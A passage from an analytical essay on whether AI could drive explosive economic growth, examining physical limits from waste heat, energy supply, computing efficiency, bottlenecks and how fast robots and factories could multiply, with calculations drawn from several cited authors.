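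He suggests reading the infinity in Roodman's model as the fastest possible growth until the economy reaches its limits, rather than using the limit to rule out an explosion. By his count of atoms, output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for 20. The speed of light shortens the 250-year period, because an economy could not use the whole galaxy in that time. By a rough calculation from the density of nearby stars, an economy that doubled every year would reach the output of today's world economy per atom within reach after about 205 years. With explosive growth of 30% a year, it would take about 550 years. The supply of atoms and the speed of light would allow centuries of explosive growth, though other limits could stop it much sooner.

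The limit does not make an explosion likely either. Ordinary growth could continue for thousands of years before reaching it, so the limit is not evidence of a change this century. Karnofsky expects a change soon because growth has accelerated in the past and advanced AI may be coming. The essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts similar physical limits but suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. World output has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to 3.5% a year. Earlier in history, three doublings normally brought faster growth. The essay concludes that it is overconfident to be more than about 90% sure of faster growth in the future.

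Some readers asked Karnofsky why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers that far more people will probably live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, and that what we do now might affect them, for example by preventing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. He also thinks the long view corrects people's tendency to assume that the conditions of the last few generations are stable, which makes them dismiss strange predictions too quickly. This is a fair reason to consider such predictions, but a prediction of explosive growth this century would still need its own evidence.

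## How soon energy and waste heat would stop fast growth

Producing anything takes energy, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The world now uses about 633 exajoules (1 EJ is 10^18 joules) a year, an average of 20 trillion watts, and the resulting heat warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree Celsius. If energy use kept growing exponentially, the heat would become a problem long before the economy ran short of atoms.

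### How close the ceilings are

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, extends the recent growth of energy use, which he rounds to 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. He finds the Earth's temperature by balancing the heat that arrives against the heat that leaves:

absorbed sunlight + energy people use = σ × (Earth's surface area) × T^4

T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. Murphy then adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect. Because of the fourth power, a little extra heat barely changes the temperature, but exponential growth eventually makes the extra heat large enough to matter. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, about when people would be using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In about 1,300 years they would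 need the Sun's entire output. Murphy expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

Nachtrieb and Smith put the same reasoning into a formula that works for any growth rate:

t = k/r

If energy use grows at a rate r per year, it reaches a given ceiling in t = k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to today's use. The calculated value of k is 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 10 for enough waste heat to boil the oceans, and 30.6 for the Sun's whole output. The oceans would therefore boil in about 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and in about 67 years at 15%.

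Fusion would not prevent waste heat from stopping fast growth. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater could supply 15.8 trillion EJ, enough for 25 billion years at today's rate of use. If energy use grew 15% a year, the deuterium would last 147 years, but waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable 80 years before it ran out.

These dates depend on the logarithm of the ceilings, so errors in the ceilings change them little. For example, Nachtrieb and Smith leave out the greenhouse effect when they calculate the boiling date, but including it in Murphy's way brings the date forward by only about four years. The growth rate is a much weaker part of their argument. They apply the recent 15% growth rate of AI's electricity use to all 633 EJ of world energy use, although they put AI's share at 1.5% of the world's electricity, or only about 1.5 EJ a year.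 If AI's use grew from there at 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to reach today's total energy use and 107 years to boil the oceans. The 1.5 EJ figure is itself probably too high for AI alone, since the data behind it cover data centres in general.

They also project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050. At their own growth rates of 15% for AI and 2.9% for all electricity, this would happen nearer 2059. Either date depends on AI's electricity use continuing to grow at 15% for decades, and they list several reasons it might slow, including higher energy prices and more efficient chips.

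Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that the obvious next step is to collect solar power in space. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which could profit from that. But the physics does support using the power in orbit, where a data centre can radiate its heat into space without warming the Earth. Power beamed down from orbit would still heat the Earth, just as fusion does.

Collecting sunlight on the ground adds little heat, because most of that light would have warmed the Earth anyway. A solar panel mainly changes where and when the light turns into heat, though it adds some heat if it replaces a surface that reflects more light, such as pale desert sand. The Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, and capturing that as well would warm the planet by roughly 24 °C, before counting any feedbacks. Up to that point, the main limit on solar power is the area available for panels.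 About half of the sunlight reaches the ground, land covers 29% of the Earth, and ordinary panels convert about a fifth of the light into electricity. Covering all the land with them would therefore supply roughly 250 times today's energy use.

### How long growth could last below the ceilings

The table is a new calculation, not taken from any of these authors. It assumes that energy use rises in proportion to output, starting from 633 EJ a year. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, and the last column shows how long before that date an economy following the curve would reach each ceiling.

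| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually | Time left on Roodman's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1 °C | 95 | 154 | 17 | 7 | 2 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 307 | 35 | 13 | 2 months |
| Waste heat boils the oceans | 22,000 | 338 | 38 | 14 | 1 month |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,030 | 117 | 44 | half a minute |

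The 1 °C row leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably double or triple the warming, and the oceans, which would delay it. People might accept more than one degree or object to less, since one degree is not a physical barrier. But the next degree would follow soon, because at 30% growth the heat doubles every two and a half years.

These ceilings rule out anything like infinite output, but not explosive growth. On Roodman's fitted curve, growth passes 30% a year six or seven years before the infinite date, when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. Waste heat would then be warming the Earth by about 0.1 °C, if none of the energy came from sunlight collected on the ground. Growth could be explosive for four or five years on this curve before the warming reached 1 °C. This period is shorter on a curve with the same B that starts from today's actual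 growth of about 3%. The economy must then become about 66 times larger before growth reaches 30%, and it hits the 1 °C ceiling within a year or two after that. An economy that reached 30% by another route, such as rapid automation, would have the full 17 years.

### Getting more output from each unit of energy

Energy use has risen more slowly than output. According to Murphy, the energy used per dollar of GWP has fallen by about 1.1% a year, so energy growth of about 2% has supported output growth of about 3%. If this decline continued at the same pace, the 1 °C ceiling would be reached in 246 years instead of 154 with 3% growth, but only in 18 years instead of 17 with 30% growth.

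The decline in energy use per dollar of output might instead depend on growth itself, because new machines are usually more efficient than the ones they replace. If a third of all growth continued to come from better use of energy, output could grow about 930-fold by the time energy use had risen 95-fold, which would take 26 years at 30% growth a year. This assumption is more favourable to explosive growth, but it requires energy use per dollar to fall by almost 90%.

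Murphy doubts that such large gains remain. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. At 30% growth, even a tenfold improvement would delay reaching each ceiling by only about nine years.

Computing has far more room. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

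minimum energy per bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, uses roughly 60 million times as much for each simple arithmetic operation. An operation may erase many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but energy efficiency could probably still improve many thousandfold. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's limit.

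An economy that consisted mostly of computation could therefore grow enormously without using more energy. Murphy argues that even this growth must stop soon after energy use stops growing. If half the economy depended on physical resources in fixed supply while total output grew tenfold per century, the physical share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would then be almost free, although nobody could produce more of them. Murphy finds this absurd, since one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

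Murphy is probably right that people would bid up the price of energy if its supply were fixed, since they need it. But if energy keeps a constant share of spending, its price can rise in step with income while the rest of the economy still improves. Growth in output then slows only if people cannot find ways to get more value from the same energy, which Murphy's argument about prices does not show.

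### Why distant ceilings may not be the ones that matter

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the physical limits are distant. They estimate that physics would allow at least 10^40 computing operations a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10^17 workers, or more than ten million for each person alive.

Landauer's limit supports this estimate. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the work would take about 45 times today's energy use. But computers would have to become much more efficient than the brain, because 10^17 workers running on the brain's 20 watts or so would need about twelve times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With the amount of energy that causes 1 °C of warming, computers as efficient as brains could run about 10^14 workers, over ten thousand for each living person. So Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion holds even with a much smaller workforce than they assume.

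They also compare energy use with incoming sunlight and find that energy use could grow by three or four orders of magnitude. This overstates the room for growth in an economy that runs on fusion, because waste heat becomes a problem after about two orders of magnitude.

Davidson replies to a related worry, that technology itself will reach a physical maximum. Even then, he points out, a fully automated economy can grow by building more machines. Its growth rate is

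A_max·s − δ

A_max is the most output a unit of capital can produce in a year, s is the share of output reinvested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that each year capital can produce at most half its own value and 5% of it wears out. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output then grows at 5% a year, and one that reinvests four-fifths grows at 35%. In this model, growth can become explosive without better technology, but people would have to consume a much smaller share of output.

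The formula assumes that every new machine can have as much energy, land and material as the old ones. Growth can continue even if each machine can only do so much, but not once the Earth can't power any more machines.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", so a single input could hold back everything else. Suppose a product takes ten hours to make, and one of those hours cannot be shortened. Even if machines reduce the other nine to nothing, production becomes only ten times faster.

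Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a much higher limit, a hundredfold, for a similar case in which a tenth of all tasks resist automation. In their model, workers released from the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth, which then has ten times as many workers. This multiplies the tenfold gain from automating the other tasks. If a quarter of tasks remain and tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the limit falls to eightfold.

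Moving workers to a task helps when the task is short of labour, but extra workers cannot enlarge a fixed supply of land or energy. The essential-task argument is therefore stronger for physical resources than for most jobs, provided the economy can neither get more of the resource nor do without it. Davidson doubts that this happens often, because the economy contains a huge range of essential tasks and none has yet permanently stopped productivity from rising.

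Most economists who expect bottlenecks expect them to come from human labour. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates only slowly because tasks done by people hold back tasks done by rapidly improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their model puts output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the vast majority of these limiting tasks, or "weak links", must be automated before growth can accelerate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a faster scenario from Jones, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and objects that earlier automation would bring at least 30% by then. The disagreement is about how soon AI can take over the remaining human tasks, so the limits on energy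 do little to settle it.

### How fast factories and power plants could multiply

Even if all human tasks were automated, growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines, which is the physical version of Ord's generation time. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines take over, because small things can be built faster.

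The essay roughly estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year. American manufacturing produces value equal to about half of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better management by AI might shorten that. The essay predicts that robots will multiply faster as they become cheaper to make, and cites rats, whose numbers can double in about six weeks, as evidence that complex things can reproduce quickly. Animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they grow from existing food, whereas robots need mines, chip factories and power stations. The essay acknowledges that any of these might improve more slowly and hold back the rest.

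According to the essay, energy will probably set the final limit on the number of robots. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each. This estimate excludes the energy needed to build the robots and supply their materials. Today's economy uses about 2,400 watts per person, and at that rate the same sunlight would support about 4 trillion robots, still around 500 per person.

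*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates a similar speed from more detailed data. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work and most output went into expansion. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, so the energy ceilings apply to it more directly than to GWP.

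Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling requires growth of 19% a year. World electricity use has recently grown by 2.9% a year, a rate that doubles it in 24 years, so the power industry would have to expand more than six times as fast from the start. If all energy use followed Binder's schedule and then doubled every year, it would reach 95 times today's level in about 11 years.

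Solar power would avoid most of the heat, but Binder estimates that an economy relying on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years. Supplying 95 times today's energy use with ordinary panels would also take nearly 40% of the world's land, unless people put many of the panels at sea or in orbit. Competition for land could therefore slow a solar economy well before it used all the available sunlight.

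Fuel could run short even sooner. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's remaining oil would last about 170 years at current production. If production grew by 30% a year, it would run out in about 15 years. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but thinks other minerals are plentiful enough. He argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm. His argument is good on cost but weaker on speed, because a shortage of even a cheap material can delay production if new mines take years to open.

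The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, says producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Forethought's essay replies that shortages have never capped growth, because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or mined more. But they had much longer to do it. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 115 years to become 30 times larger, while one growing at 30% takes 13. AI might find substitutes much faster than people have, but someone would still have to build the mines and factories to produce them.

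Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the beginning of farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slowing population growth. From this they estimate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster. They lower the estimate after considering energy, land and capital individually, and judge it unlikely that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. Davidson puts the chance that any bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than half, but adds that he has spent very little time on the question. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, and neither estimate comes from a detailed study of how fast mines and power stations could expand.
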